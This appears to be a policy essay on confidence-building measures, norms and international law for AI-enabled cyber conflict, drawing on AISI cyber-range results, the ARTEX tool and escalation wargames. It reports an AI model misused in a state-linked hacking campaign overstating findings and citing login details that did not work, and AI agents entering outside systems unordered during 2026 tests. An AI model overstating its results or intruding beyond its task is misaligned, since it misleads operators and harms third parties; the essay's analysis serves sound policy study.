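# Confidence-building measures and arms control for AI-enabled cyber conflict between rival powers

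## AI-enabled cyber operations and the three kinds of agreement that limit conflict

A cyber operation is an action by a state, or by people working for it, inside another party's computer systems to spy, prepare an attack or cause damage. States have run these operations for more than three decades. In an AI-enabled cyber operation, an AI system does a substantial part of the work, under human direction or on its own. Companies and governments have reported a growing number of these since 2025. Arms-control treaties are legally binding agreements that limit or ban weapons or ways of using them, and none covers cyber operations, with or without AI. Governments rely instead on general international law, voluntary standards agreed at the United Nations, and contact lines and promises between rivals. How much these can help depends on what a cyber operation consists of, what AI adds to it, and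 what a state commits to when it signs a treaty rather than endorsing a standard or opening a contact line.

### The stages of a cyber operation

Most operations follow the same few stages. The operators look for a weakness, such as a flaw in a program, a stolen password or an employee they can deceive, and use it to enter one machine. They then move through the network, gaining wider access rights, until they reach the systems they are after. There they copy data, alter it or shut something down. *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) divides this sequence into two phases, getting access to a target and producing an effect on it, and points out that each step depends on its own set of conditions. For example, access that worked last month can fail today because the target's owner has changed the network.

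Spying, preparing an attack and attacking differ mainly in the last stage. A spy copies data and leaves systems running. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026), Salt Typhoon, Microsoft's name for a China-based group, had compromised at least eight US telecommunications providers by December 2024. It stole call records and intercepted the calls and texts of people in government and politics. Operators preparing an attack may take no data and cause no damage, but they keep a way back in so that they can cause damage later if ordered. An attack disables or destroys systems. Bahrami and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the malicious software that disrupted Iran's nuclear programme in 2009, and the brief loss of power in Caracas as US forces moved into Venezuela.

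Shannon Bugos of the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, defines an offensive cyber operation in *Arms Control Tomorrow* (2023) as a hostile activity that aims to compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the information a computer handles. This means that outsiders see the data, somebody alters or erases it, or its proper users can't get at it. Bugos adds that a defender who detects an intruder learns little or nothing about what the intruder wants. A government that finds foreign code in the control network of its power grid may not know whether the code is there for spying or to prepare an attack.

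Cyber operations have so far been more useful for espionage than for combat. A spy needs to succeed only once and can do so at any time, while a military commander needs an effect that is predictable, timely and repeatable. Bahrami and colleagues find that cyber operations have mattered on the battlefield only where the attacker was already far stronger, as Russia was in Georgia in 2008. Russia's opening cyberattacks against Ukraine in 2022 were limited in scale, and the Ukrainians recovered quickly. The paper attributes these limits to human labour: how fast analysts can develop targets, how many campaigns one team can sustain, and how soon it can rebuild a tool after using it. Its thesis is that AI could relieve these shortages. The historical argument is better supported than the forecast, and two of the five authors work at Dreadnode, a company that builds AI agents for offensive cyber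 operations.

### Three roles for AI

In the mildest case, AI makes human operators faster, but they still run every stage themselves. Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026) describes North Korean groups expanding their use of AI across their operations, some much further than others. Because people still make the decisions, a foreign government has the same kind of culprit to hold responsible as before.

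A state's operators can hand the work to an AI agent, a system that uses software tools to pursue a task over many steps with little human input between them. The first detailed public account of such an operation came from Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models. In November 2025 it reported that a group which it judged with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at four to six decision points in each campaign. The group broke into a small number of its targets. Claude at times overstated its findings, and its reports included login details that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. All of this is Anthropic's own account of the misuse of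 its product, and the company published few technical details that outsiders could test.

A year later, state hackers no longer needed to misuse a company's model in quite this way. In July 2026 somebody published ARTEX, a free tool whose AI agents plan and carry out the steps towards a goal set by the operator. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) reports that by November the company had seen Salt Typhoon, other Chinese and North Korean groups, and criminals working for money using it. One group aligned with the Chinese state went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours, according to Help Net Security, and in another case an agent went from its first search to taking data in five minutes. *Microsoft: China's Salt Typhoon hackers are using Artex* (Greig, 2026) relays press reports that attackers allegedly used the tool against the CIA and two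 other US intelligence bodies.

Microsoft describes groups using AI agents to speed up their existing work, but its account leaves open how much of any operation the agents ran alone. ARTEX also brings no new methods of attack, and it is easy to detect. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that such tools "trade stealth for speed", though it expects that later tools may not. The use of AI does not show that a state was behind an attack. In November 2026 Canada, Britain and the European Commission all disclosed AI-assisted attacks on their own systems; Canada named no attacker and did not link its attack to the other two, according to WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026).

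An AI agent can also intrude on outside systems without anyone ordering it to. A company or laboratory gives the agent some other task, often a test, and the agent enters those systems while carrying it out. This happened several times in 2026, including in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes its own incident. To the victim, such an intrusion can look like any other. Attribution, the work of establishing who carried out a cyber operation and for whom, may then lead correctly to a company in a rival country even though nobody decided to attack.

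### What current systems can do

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model must take over without human help. The best known, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview doubled the number of successful attempts a month later.

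| Simulated network | Model | Published | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (32 steps, weak defences) | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial systems) | Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened, no planted weakness) | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | none |
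| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

AISI also tracks a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of expert human work, that the model completes 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and the next two leading models beat that trend as well. The measurement has since reached its limit, because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more and the newest models solve nearly all of them. AISI caps how much text a model may process per task to keep the tasks hard enough to measure progress. It is clear enough that the horizon is growing, but I would not rely on any particular doubling time.

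In the newest result, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy, a range that AISI spent five months building with the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike the earlier ranges, it has no deliberate way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that the testers had switched off the cyber safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work.

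AISI wants readers to treat these findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). However, Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that a set-up error gave both models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no login details. The test therefore provides much evidence about moving through a hardened network but little about breaking into one from outside. The network also had no human defenders. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the NCSC cautioned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. He also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

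OpenAI had reached a similar judgement about GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, when it gave the model its top cyber rating, "Critical"; it had rated earlier models no higher than "High". On OpenAI's scale, a Critical model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention, or can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. A company may rate its own product too high or too low, but AISI said its December results support the rating. Results from an outside test were more uneven. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges in one suite, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the most difficult class.

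Safeguards offer less protection against states than against ordinary criminals. A government can run an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter, on its own machines, where no company monitors it. AISI found that two recent open-weight models matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

### Treaty, norm and confidence-building measure

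A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law. In an arms-control treaty, a state accepts limits on its weapons or how it uses them, usually with some form of verification, which lets each party check that the others are complying. A state that breaks the treaty acts unlawfully, and the other parties can demand that it stop. After a serious breach, they may suspend the treaty or leave it, but there is no international police force to enforce it. The limits also end when the treaty does. New START, which capped US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

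A norm of responsible state behaviour is a voluntary standard for what states should and should not do with information and communications technologies (ICTs, the UN's usual term for what others call cyber). The UN lists eleven such norms. A state that endorses them makes a political commitment, and the consequences of breaking one are also political: public accusation, lost standing, perhaps sanctions. Such a commitment is weaker than law, but it still matters. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024), in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration*, observe that lying is easier where no agreed rules provide the language for "naming and shaming". An act that breaks a norm may also break international law, and any legal consequences then come from that law.

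A confidence-building measure (CBM) makes a state's actions or intentions easier to interpret without limiting its weapons. Examples include a contact point, advance notice of an exercise, and an exchange of military doctrine. Shoker and colleagues stress that CBMs need little initial trust, usually have no legal force, and let a state withdraw in protest at a rival's actions. They define the term more broadly than many do, including measures that restrict capabilities, which are hard to distinguish from arms control.

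The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 is the classic Cold War example of a CBM. US and Soviet warships had spent years shadowing and harassing each other, and sometimes collided. The agreement required their captains to keep clear of each other's formations, signal their intentions when manoeuvring close by, and refrain from mock attacks, such as aiming guns or missile launchers at a passing ship. The two sides also gave several days' notice of dangerous activity on the high seas, exchanged information about incidents through their naval attachés, and met each year to review complaints. The agreement was legally binding, which is unusual for a CBM, but it counts as one because it governed how the two navies behaved near each other without limiting their size or armament. It also gave the navies a routine way to raise violations before they became disputes between governments.

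Such practices can continue after relations worsen. Shoker and colleagues give the example of Russia, which kept notifying the United States of missile launches after invading Ukraine, under an exchange that dates from the Cold War. The United States would also have learned something if the notices had stopped.

In 2023, Bugos thought that governments could achieve norms and CBMs for new military technologies within five years, while more formal arrangements would take up to ten years or longer. This second group includes agreements that are more formal than CBMs but not legally binding, so the three kinds overlap. For instance, a promise between two presidents not to attack a certain target restrains conduct as a treaty might, but it is only a political commitment.

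The role AI plays in an operation affects which of these instruments can help. Treaties and norms can restrain a government that is deciding whether to send an AI agent into a rival's network. If an agent enters without orders, the government has made no such decision, although it could still promise to supervise its laboratories. A CBM may help more in this case. Shoker and colleagues propose that states share the results of tests on their AI systems, including known faults, because a later claim that a malfunction caused an incident would then be easier to believe. They concede that testing gives only a partial view of what a model can do. A state could also misuse the disclosure by blaming a deliberate operation on a fault it had already declared.

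## How a cyber operation could lead to war, and what AI changes

No cyber operation has yet started a war between states. A government that wants a war has easier ways to begin one, so most of the worry is about inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows because one side mistakes the other's act for a step towards war. In *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (2020), James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment traces how this could happen between nuclear-armed states. He concentrates on intrusions into nuclear command systems, the networks that warn of an attack, inform leaders and carry their orders to the weapons.

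### Ways to misread an intrusion

Suppose one of two rivals in a crisis wants to know whether the other is preparing its missiles. Its operators enter the other's command network only to watch, and the target's defenders find their code. Working out what the code can do takes time, possibly more than the crisis allows. Even if the defenders establish that it can only copy data, the intruder could send destructive code through the same vulnerability until they find and fix it. Stolen data can also help an attacker, for instance by revealing where mobile missiles are. Acton adds that a state seldom learns whether its camouflage has worked against satellites, but a state that finds an intruder in its network knows that some of its defences have failed. The target's leaders may then disperse their missiles or issue a nuclear threat, which alarms the spying state, or in the extreme case use a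 weapon because they expect to lose it.

This pressure is strongest for governments that fear losing their whole arsenal to a first strike, as China's and Russia's do. The United States fears this less but could make a different mistake. If American officials thought during a war that Russia was attacking their early-warning system, they might conclude that Moscow wanted to weaken US missile defences before launching nuclear weapons. In 2018, the United States explicitly kept open the option of a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on such systems.

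Attackers can also hit nuclear systems while aiming at something else, because some satellites, radars and communication links serve both conventional and nuclear forces. Specialists call this overlap entanglement. *For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019) examines what attacks on such dual-use systems could lead to in a conventional war. The United States has dual-use systems for both early warning and communication, and China and Russia may too. Every nuclear-armed state except Britain also has missiles or aircraft that can carry either conventional or nuclear weapons. A navy that disables its enemy's communications to win a battle at sea may therefore cut a link that also carries nuclear orders, and the enemy cannot tell which use the attacker meant to disrupt. In *Multidomain escalation risks* (2026), the Stockholm research institute SIPRI expects entanglement to increase. It cites Spider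 Web, Ukraine's 2025 drone strike on Russian bomber bases, as a conventional operation that also affected nuclear forces.

Malicious code can spread further than the attacker intended. Its effects are harder to predict than a bomb's because attackers rely on intelligence about how the target's networks connect, which may be incomplete, and they cannot test the code on the real target without risking its discovery. Code meant for a supply depot could end up in a network that controls nuclear missiles, where the victim would take it for a deliberate attack. Physically separating the nuclear network reduces this risk, but Acton warns that it does not eliminate it. Unintended damage to non-nuclear systems could also be dangerous. An article in War on the Rocks, a US site on defence policy, imagines an Israeli or Iranian operation that does more harm than intended and provokes an armed response.

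The victim may also blame the wrong country. China, Russia and North Korea all have reasons to get into American nuclear command systems. Investigators need time to tell one intruder from another, and in a crisis officials may not wait. In February 1998, as the United States prepared to bomb Iraq, it discovered a break-in to its military networks. Richard Clarke, then at the White House, said officials "assumed" Iraq was responsible, but the intruders were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States. Acton accepts that officials who know their evidence is weak may hold back, so it is debatable how dangerous such a mistake would be.

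Even without an intrusion, a government that believes a rival could attack without leaving a trace may blame that rival for an ordinary fault in an ageing warning system. In peacetime, the same fear might lead states to remove the electronic locks that prevent an unauthorised launch, in case a hacker uses them to block an authorised one. States might also let junior officers fire if they lose contact with the capital.

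### Volt Typhoon in a crisis over Taiwan

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group that Washington says works for the Chinese state, which Beijing denies. In February 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency and the FBI announced that the group had entered the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water companies, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies judged that it was preparing to disrupt these services in a major crisis or conflict, partly because its targets made little sense for ordinary spying.

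During a crisis over Taiwan, a power company that serves an American naval base might find the group's tools in its network. The tools would look the same whether the group was still collecting information, Beijing was holding the access in reserve, or an order to use it had already gone out and the base would soon lose power. US officials who assumed the worst might send the fleet to sea early and disable the servers through which the group works. Chinese leaders who had not ordered an attack on the grid would then see American ships leaving port and their own operators losing access. They might conclude that Washington had decided to fight and that they must use their remaining access before they lost it.

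Cyber capabilities seem to work best by surprise, so a state that already expects war has a reason to use them early. The cyberattack then comes before the war or hastens it. Healey and Jervis (2020) call this an "escalation inversion" in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*.

If Washington is right about Volt Typhoon, the preparation is deliberate, but the two sides could misread the timing. The nuclear danger is more speculative because the agencies described intrusions into civilian infrastructure, although military bases buy electricity and telephone services from civilian companies. The discovery has not so far brought the two countries close to fighting. Washington issued public warnings and, with a court's approval, removed the group's software from hundreds of American routers, but it did so in peacetime, with months to plan.

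### The record of restraint

Such mild responses are the norm. Marks (2019), in *Hacking back may be less risky than we thought*, reports on two studies that support this. In one, for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen concluded that cyberattacks neither provoke nor deter further cyberattacks. Some researchers go further and argue that cyber operations help calm disputes. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research centre that advises the government, describes a 2019 Atlantic Council brief that calls them "offramps" because they let great powers put pressure on each other without moving troops.

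Erica Borghard (who now publishes as Erica Lonergan) and Shawn Lonergan (2019) offer an explanation for why cyber operations have rarely escalated. They reason from how operations work rather than from an experiment or a sample. A state that wants to strike back may not have access ready to a suitable target. If it does, the effect is uncertain and often small. Leaders also hesitate to use an attack tool because it may not work again once the victim has seen it. Finally, a government has little reason to answer limited damage with bombs.

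Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution tested how the American public reacts to cyberattacks. Slides by Schneider, published by the research company NSI (2018), appear to describe their design. Respondents read one of nine versions of an attack on an American power plant. The versions varied the means (cyber, conventional or nuclear) and the effect, such as economic damage or loss of life, so the researchers could compare attacks that did the same harm by different means. Marks reports that about 1,000 people took part, and that in many cases they would not endorse even digital retaliation for a cyberattack as damaging as an air strike. *Responding to Uncertainty*, a later study of the same question, notes that it is unclear why cyberattacks draw less support for retaliation, since people react to cyber and conventional terrorism in similar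 ways.

Other surveys have mostly found similar restraint. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) reports wargames and a survey of 800 people recruited online. In the survey, 52 per cent chose to de-escalate, 30 per cent preferred a minor diplomatic or economic step and 18 per cent wanted to escalate. The public is a poor guide to how decision-makers would respond, but practitioners surveyed for the dissertation *The cyber spiral* also regarded cyber activity as much less escalatory than physical force. However, Leal and Musgrave (2023) found in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace* that Americans support retaliation in kind and want to go further as damage and deaths mount. Restraint may therefore depend on cyberattacks having done little harm so far.

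The wargames in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) come closest to a nuclear crisis. Between 2018 and 2020, 580 players took part in 115 teams, with each team acting as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear power. About 71 per cent of players were American and more than half were senior professionals, though only about one in six claimed nuclear expertise. In the milder crisis, a neighbouring nuclear power stirred up a revolt in a border region and claimed the territory. In the more serious one, it invaded and readied its nuclear forces. The researchers randomly gave each team a cyber weapon that would probably shut down the neighbour's nuclear command, a similar weakness in its own command, both, or neither.

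| What the team had | Nuclear alert, milder crisis | Cyberattack on nuclear command, graver crisis | Nuclear use, graver crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber weapon only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Cyber weapon and weakness | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Weakness only | 28% | just over 30% (both groups without a weapon) | none |
| Neither | 28% | just over 30% (both groups without a weapon) | none |

None of the teams with only a weakness used nuclear weapons, which is evidence against the idea that fear of losing one's weapons drove escalation. Many of their players said that the weakness made them more cautious because they doubted that their own weapons would work. Teams took the greatest risks when they trusted their own cyber weapon. In the graver crisis, 43 teams wrote plans that included trying to disable the neighbour's nuclear forces. Of these, 39 relied on a cyberattack against its command, and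 19 of the 39 combined it with attacks by other means. Some teams without such a weapon wrote one into their plans anyway. The nuclear figures rest on few cases, since 21 per cent here means five teams.

Weakness also had a slower effect that troubled Schneider and colleagues. Some teams responded to the weakness by letting lower-level commanders launch nuclear weapons or by planning to automate the launch, and either step makes an accident more likely.

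These results count against the idea that leaders will panic and strike first. The researchers deliberately made the cyber weapon better than any that is likely to exist, so that a weak effect in the game would imply a weak effect in reality. The game is weaker evidence about the misreadings that Acton describes, because the researchers told each team plainly what the neighbour could do. No player had to decide what an ambiguous piece of code was for, or who had planted it. The teams also made one move per crisis, without a live opponent who could misinterpret it.

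Schneider acknowledges in *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (Texas National Security Review, 2026) that researchers have plenty of data on cyber operations alone but little on how they interact with nuclear weapons. Healey and Jervis think the calm in cyber conflict so far may not survive an acute crisis, when governments would be less willing to treat a cyberattack as a harmless way for a rival to release pressure.

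### What AI adds

Researchers ran these games and surveys before AI agents could carry out an intrusion largely on their own. The case that AI will weaken restraint so far rests mostly on argument, which Bahrami and colleagues build from concepts and case studies. They start from the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer's observation that operators who gain speed, intensity or control usually lose some of the other two. If AI agents relax this trade-off, attackers might damage systems faster than the victim can repair them, and an outage that now lasts hours would continue for as long as the attacks did. That would remove one of Borghard and Lonergan's main reasons for calm, the limited harm that cyberattacks do. It would also bring the harm closer to the level at which Leal and Musgrave's respondents wanted to escalate.

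The conclusion follows if the premise is true, but the evidence for the premise is weak. AI agents have taken over simulated networks, and state groups have used such agents to steal data faster. Neither shows that AI agents can keep a defended power grid out of action for weeks.

A more common claim is that AI leaves leaders less time to decide. Intrusions have become faster, as the group that gained privileged access in under three hours showed, but how long leaders have depends on what they fear will happen next. Code that an intruder planted years ago could already act within seconds of an order, so AI changes little in a case like Volt Typhoon. It matters more when the attacker enters a crisis without access, because officials who had counted on weeks before a rival could reach a given network might have only hours. Defenders can also use AI to analyse code and trace intruders, which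 would give back some of that time, and it is unclear which effect is larger.

The campaign that Anthropic disclosed, which used Claude against about thirty organisations, is good evidence that one team can now run more intrusions at once. Any estimate of how this affects escalation is a guess about how officials will behave. More intrusions could raise the risk, because officials might misread any that defenders find, or lower it, because a government that finds intruders every week may come to treat them as routine.

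The number of capable actors is growing too. With so many groups now using ARTEX, investigators have fewer clues to tell them apart, which should make errors like the one in 1998 more likely. But uncertainty can also discourage retaliation. *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024) describes an experiment in which 2,025 American respondents supported retaliation less when they were less certain who the attacker was. The effect depended on which country they suspected, and uncertainty may not do much to discourage retaliation against a rival in the middle of a crisis.

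Intrusions that no government ordered have already been documented, such as those during the tests of 2026, but any account of how a rival would react to one in a crisis is inference. The rival's leaders might not believe that nobody ordered the intrusion, since a state trying to hide an attack would say the same thing.

The wargames suggest that an attacker's confidence is also a danger, because teams acted boldly when they believed they had a cyber weapon that worked. AI agents that can find flaws in hardened networks may convince real officials that they have such a weapon, whether or not they do. In the campaign that Anthropic disclosed, Claude overstated its findings to the operators, and an adviser who passed on such a report unchecked could give a leader the same confidence. Experiments support the link between confidence and risk-taking, but they have not yet shown that AI produces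 this confidence.

### What each path would require of an agreement

If the danger is that one side mistakes spying for an attack, the two governments need a way to ask each other about suspicious activity and a way to signal restraint. Borghard and Lonergan (2018) explain why signalling is hard in *Confidence Building Measures for the Cyber Domain*. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states agreed to announce manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops near their borders at least 21 days ahead. Observers could then check whether the troops did what their government had announced. Cyber forces prepare with few visible signs, so observers would have little to check.

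Acton instead suggests a modest assurance, in which each state would tell the others that only its head of state or government can approve an operation against nuclear command systems. This could prevent reckless operations by lower officials. But a government that found an intruder in its nuclear command systems would then have to assume that the rival's leader had approved the intrusion.

To address entanglement, states could agree to stay out of each other's nuclear forces and command systems, a possibility Acton raises. Behrens (2024), in *Cyber Transparency and the Restoration of U.S.-Russian Strategic Stability*, proposes declarations of this kind between Washington and Moscow. No inspector could verify such a promise, but each side would be searching its own networks and could respond in kind to an intruder. The parties would still have to decide whether the promise covers systems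 that also serve conventional forces. Including those systems would mean giving up useful targets in a conventional war, while excluding them would leave in place the overlap that causes the danger. More than four-fifths of the teams that held a weapon against nuclear command used it in the graver crisis, which suggests that the temptation to break the promise would be greatest in a severe crisis, when the promise is most needed.

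Code can spread by accident to targets that are off limits. An attacker whose code has spread needs a way to warn the victim quickly, even though doing so means admitting to the operation. Governments can also reduce this risk on their own. Acton recommends that people outside the cyber units, including specialists on the rival's leadership, assess risky operations before anyone approves them.

To guard against mistaken attribution, the victim needs a way to ask the suspected government about an attack and get an answer before it acts. A bare denial would do little to reassure the victim, because a guilty government would deny it too, so the accused would need to offer evidence that the other side can check. If an AI agent acted without orders, the accused government would first have to learn from the company involved what had happened. If the intruder came from a third country, the evidence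 might lie with a government that is not part of the exchange.

A contact line or a list of forbidden targets would not stop a government from being overconfident in its own cyber weapon. Schneider and colleagues recommend that states spread their nuclear command over more nodes and connections, so that a rival has reason to doubt that one attack could disable it. Schneider warns in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* that efficient, highly centralised networks can tempt a rival to strike deliberately.

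## What binding international law covers and where it stops

Since 2013, UN member states have accepted by consensus reports affirming that international law, including the UN Charter, applies to states' use of information and communications technologies (ICTs). They agree much less on how it applies. More than 100 states have published a view, alone or through a regional body, according to delegates in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), an automatic transcript of a July 2026 debate in the UN's permanent forum on ICT security. Governments made most of the rules with armies, ships and borders in mind, so states apply them to ICTs by analogy, and their analogies lead to different conclusions.

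Suppose two rivals, State A and State B, are at peace. An AI agent run from State A gets into the computers that direct the cranes and lorries at State B's largest container port, and the port closes for two days. Ships wait offshore, factories run short of parts and the losses reach tens of millions of dollars, but nobody dies and no machine breaks. Assume for now that A's military sent the agent to do this.

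In May 2020, a cyberattack on the Iranian port of Shahid Rajaee left ships and lorries queuing for days. The Washington Post reported that Israel was responsible. Iranian officials played down the damage.

### Force and self-defence

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against each other. Most governments that have published a view hold that a cyber operation counts as force if its scale and effects match those of a physical operation that would count as force. Code that opened a dam and flooded a town would qualify. Even so, Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025) records that Switzerland had to ask negotiators in July 2025 to restore such language to a draft UN report.

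The comparison gives no clear answer for the port. A navy that kept ships out for two days would be mounting a blockade, which the General Assembly listed among acts of aggression in 1974, but a dockers' strike with the same effect would not be force. France and the Netherlands have said that an operation without physical damage might still amount to force, and the Dutch mention very serious economic harm. Israel looks for expected damage or injury. Nearly all governments would probably consider two days of delay too short to count as force, but a month might be enough, and they have avoided saying how long the delay must last.

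Article 51 lets a state defend itself with force if an armed attack occurs. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks. The United States has long held that any unlawful use of force is enough. Under either reading, B could not lawfully fire missiles in reply unless the port closure was itself a use of force. Its reply would also have to be necessary and proportionate, which is hard to show once the port has reopened.

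Cuba told the July session that a cyber operation lacks the physical characteristics of an armed attack, and that treating the two alike would let states respond to cyber operations with weapons. Ukraine replied that Article 51 applies whatever means the attacker uses. Cuba has a point about escalation, since a victim that blames the wrong country could bomb an innocent one. But its rule would also deny a state the right of self-defence if a rival opened its dams through a cyber operation. Governments have so far been cautious. Albania broke off relations with Iran in 2022 over a cyberattack on its government systems, but it did not claim a right to use force.

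### Intervention and sovereignty

Even below the threshold of force, a state may not intervene in another's internal affairs. Lawyers usually count an act as intervention only if it is coercive and concerns a matter that the victim is free to decide for itself, such as its elections or foreign policy. If A closed the port and demanded that B drop its sanctions, that would clearly be intervention. If A closed it without making a demand, the act would not be coercive on a strict reading, because A was not trying to make B do anything. On a looser reading, taking control of an essential service away from a government is enough to count as coercion.

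Costa Rica leans towards the looser view. It told the July session that coercive operations against essential services may raise the issue, depending on the circumstances. New Zealand said that states agree that coercive cyber operations break the rule but have not settled when an operation becomes coercive.

A cyber operation that doesn't violate the ban on intervention might still violate sovereignty. Most states that have published a view treat sovereignty as a separate rule, which an operation can break without force or coercion. According to Costa Rica, an operation can be legally significant if it causes physical damage or loss of functionality, or interferes with the work of government. The port lost its functionality for two days, so by that standard A probably broke the law. Britain has argued since 2018 that there is no separate rule, and that an operation short of force is unlawful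 only if it amounts to intervention. If A shared Britain's view, it could admit to closing the port and still deny breaking the law.

Access that an intruder holds in reserve is even harder to classify under international law, which has never banned spying as such. Under most published positions, an intrusion breaches sovereignty only if it has some effect. The African Union took a stricter position in 2024, treating unauthorised access by a foreign state as unlawful even if nothing else happens. By that standard, A's operators would have broken the law when they entered the port's network. On the more common view, they could have stayed there for five years, as Washington says Volt Typhoon did in American networks, without clearly breaking any rule until they used their access. The misreadings that Acton describes start when defenders find the code, which may be long before the intruder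 uses that access.

### Harm that starts on a state's territory

The duty concerning territory matters most if A's government did not send the agent. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for the damage that mines in its waters did to two British warships, because Albania must have known about the mines and gave no warning. The court said every state is obliged not to knowingly let others use its territory for acts against the rights of other states. Lawyers call this obligation due diligence. It requires a state to take reasonable steps to stop such acts once it knows about them, even if those steps fail.

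France, Germany and Japan treat the duty as binding in cyberspace. The United States, Israel and New Zealand have questioned whether it is. One reason for doubt is that the UN includes the same idea in its eleven voluntary norms, which suggests that states were not already bound by it. South Africa told the July session that a state must take reasonable steps once another state has notified it of harmful activity coming from its territory.

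Notice may come too late to help the port. B would have to trace the agent and convince A's officials, who would then have to find the company running it and order it to stop. That could easily take two days. If the agent ran on rented servers in a third country, B might have to persuade that government too. It would be faster to judge A by what it should have known in advance. Few governments accept a general duty to monitor private networks. But once a company has reported that its agents left a test and entered other people's systems, as happened in 2026, its government can hardly claim to be unaware of the risk. It is unsettled whether that knowledge obliges the government to supervise the company's next test. For AI agents, this question may matter more than the arguments about coercion.

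### The law of armed conflict

If A and B were already at war, international humanitarian law would also apply. It requires the parties to direct attacks only at military objectives, to refrain from attacks expected to cause excessive harm to civilians, and to take precautions. Whoever launches an AI agent must therefore judge beforehand where it is likely to go. An agent instructed only to close the port may move into the systems of a hospital that uses the same network provider.

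Whether the rules on choosing targets apply depends largely on the word "attack", which the main treaty defines as an act of violence. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that disabling a system can be an attack even if nothing breaks, while Israel requires physical damage. On the Israeli reading, the rules would not apply to the agent, and A could shut a purely civilian port as long as it caused no physical damage. Even if the closure counts as an attack, a port that ships weapons is a lawful target, and the test of excessive harm is based on deaths, injuries and damage, leaving little room for lost income. Israel also argues that lawyers should not automatically apply rules from land or sea to cyber operations, because data has no meaningful physical form.

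UN member states have not agreed even on how to mention humanitarian law in cyberspace. In July 2025, Russia wanted every reference to it kept out of the working group's final report, and Cuba asked negotiators to delete those that remained, according to Digital Watch. A year later, 33 states led by Switzerland told the new forum that they regretted the missing language and wanted the subject made a priority. Cuba fears that accepting that humanitarian law applies in cyberspace would invite war there, but Brazil answered that, by this logic, humanitarian law would legitimise force everywhere.

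China takes a less absolute position and asks for prudence. It points out that technology companies now take part in conflicts, which makes it harder to tell civilians from combatants. The point is valid even if China's motives are suspect. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities, and lawyers have barely begun to examine when maintaining a military AI agent counts as direct participation by an engineer.

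### Who answers for an AI agent

An AI agent has no legal standing, so lawyers ask who deployed it and whether that person or body was acting for a state. The main rules come from articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat much of their content as binding custom. Under them, a state commits a wrong if conduct that legally counts as its own breaks one of its obligations.

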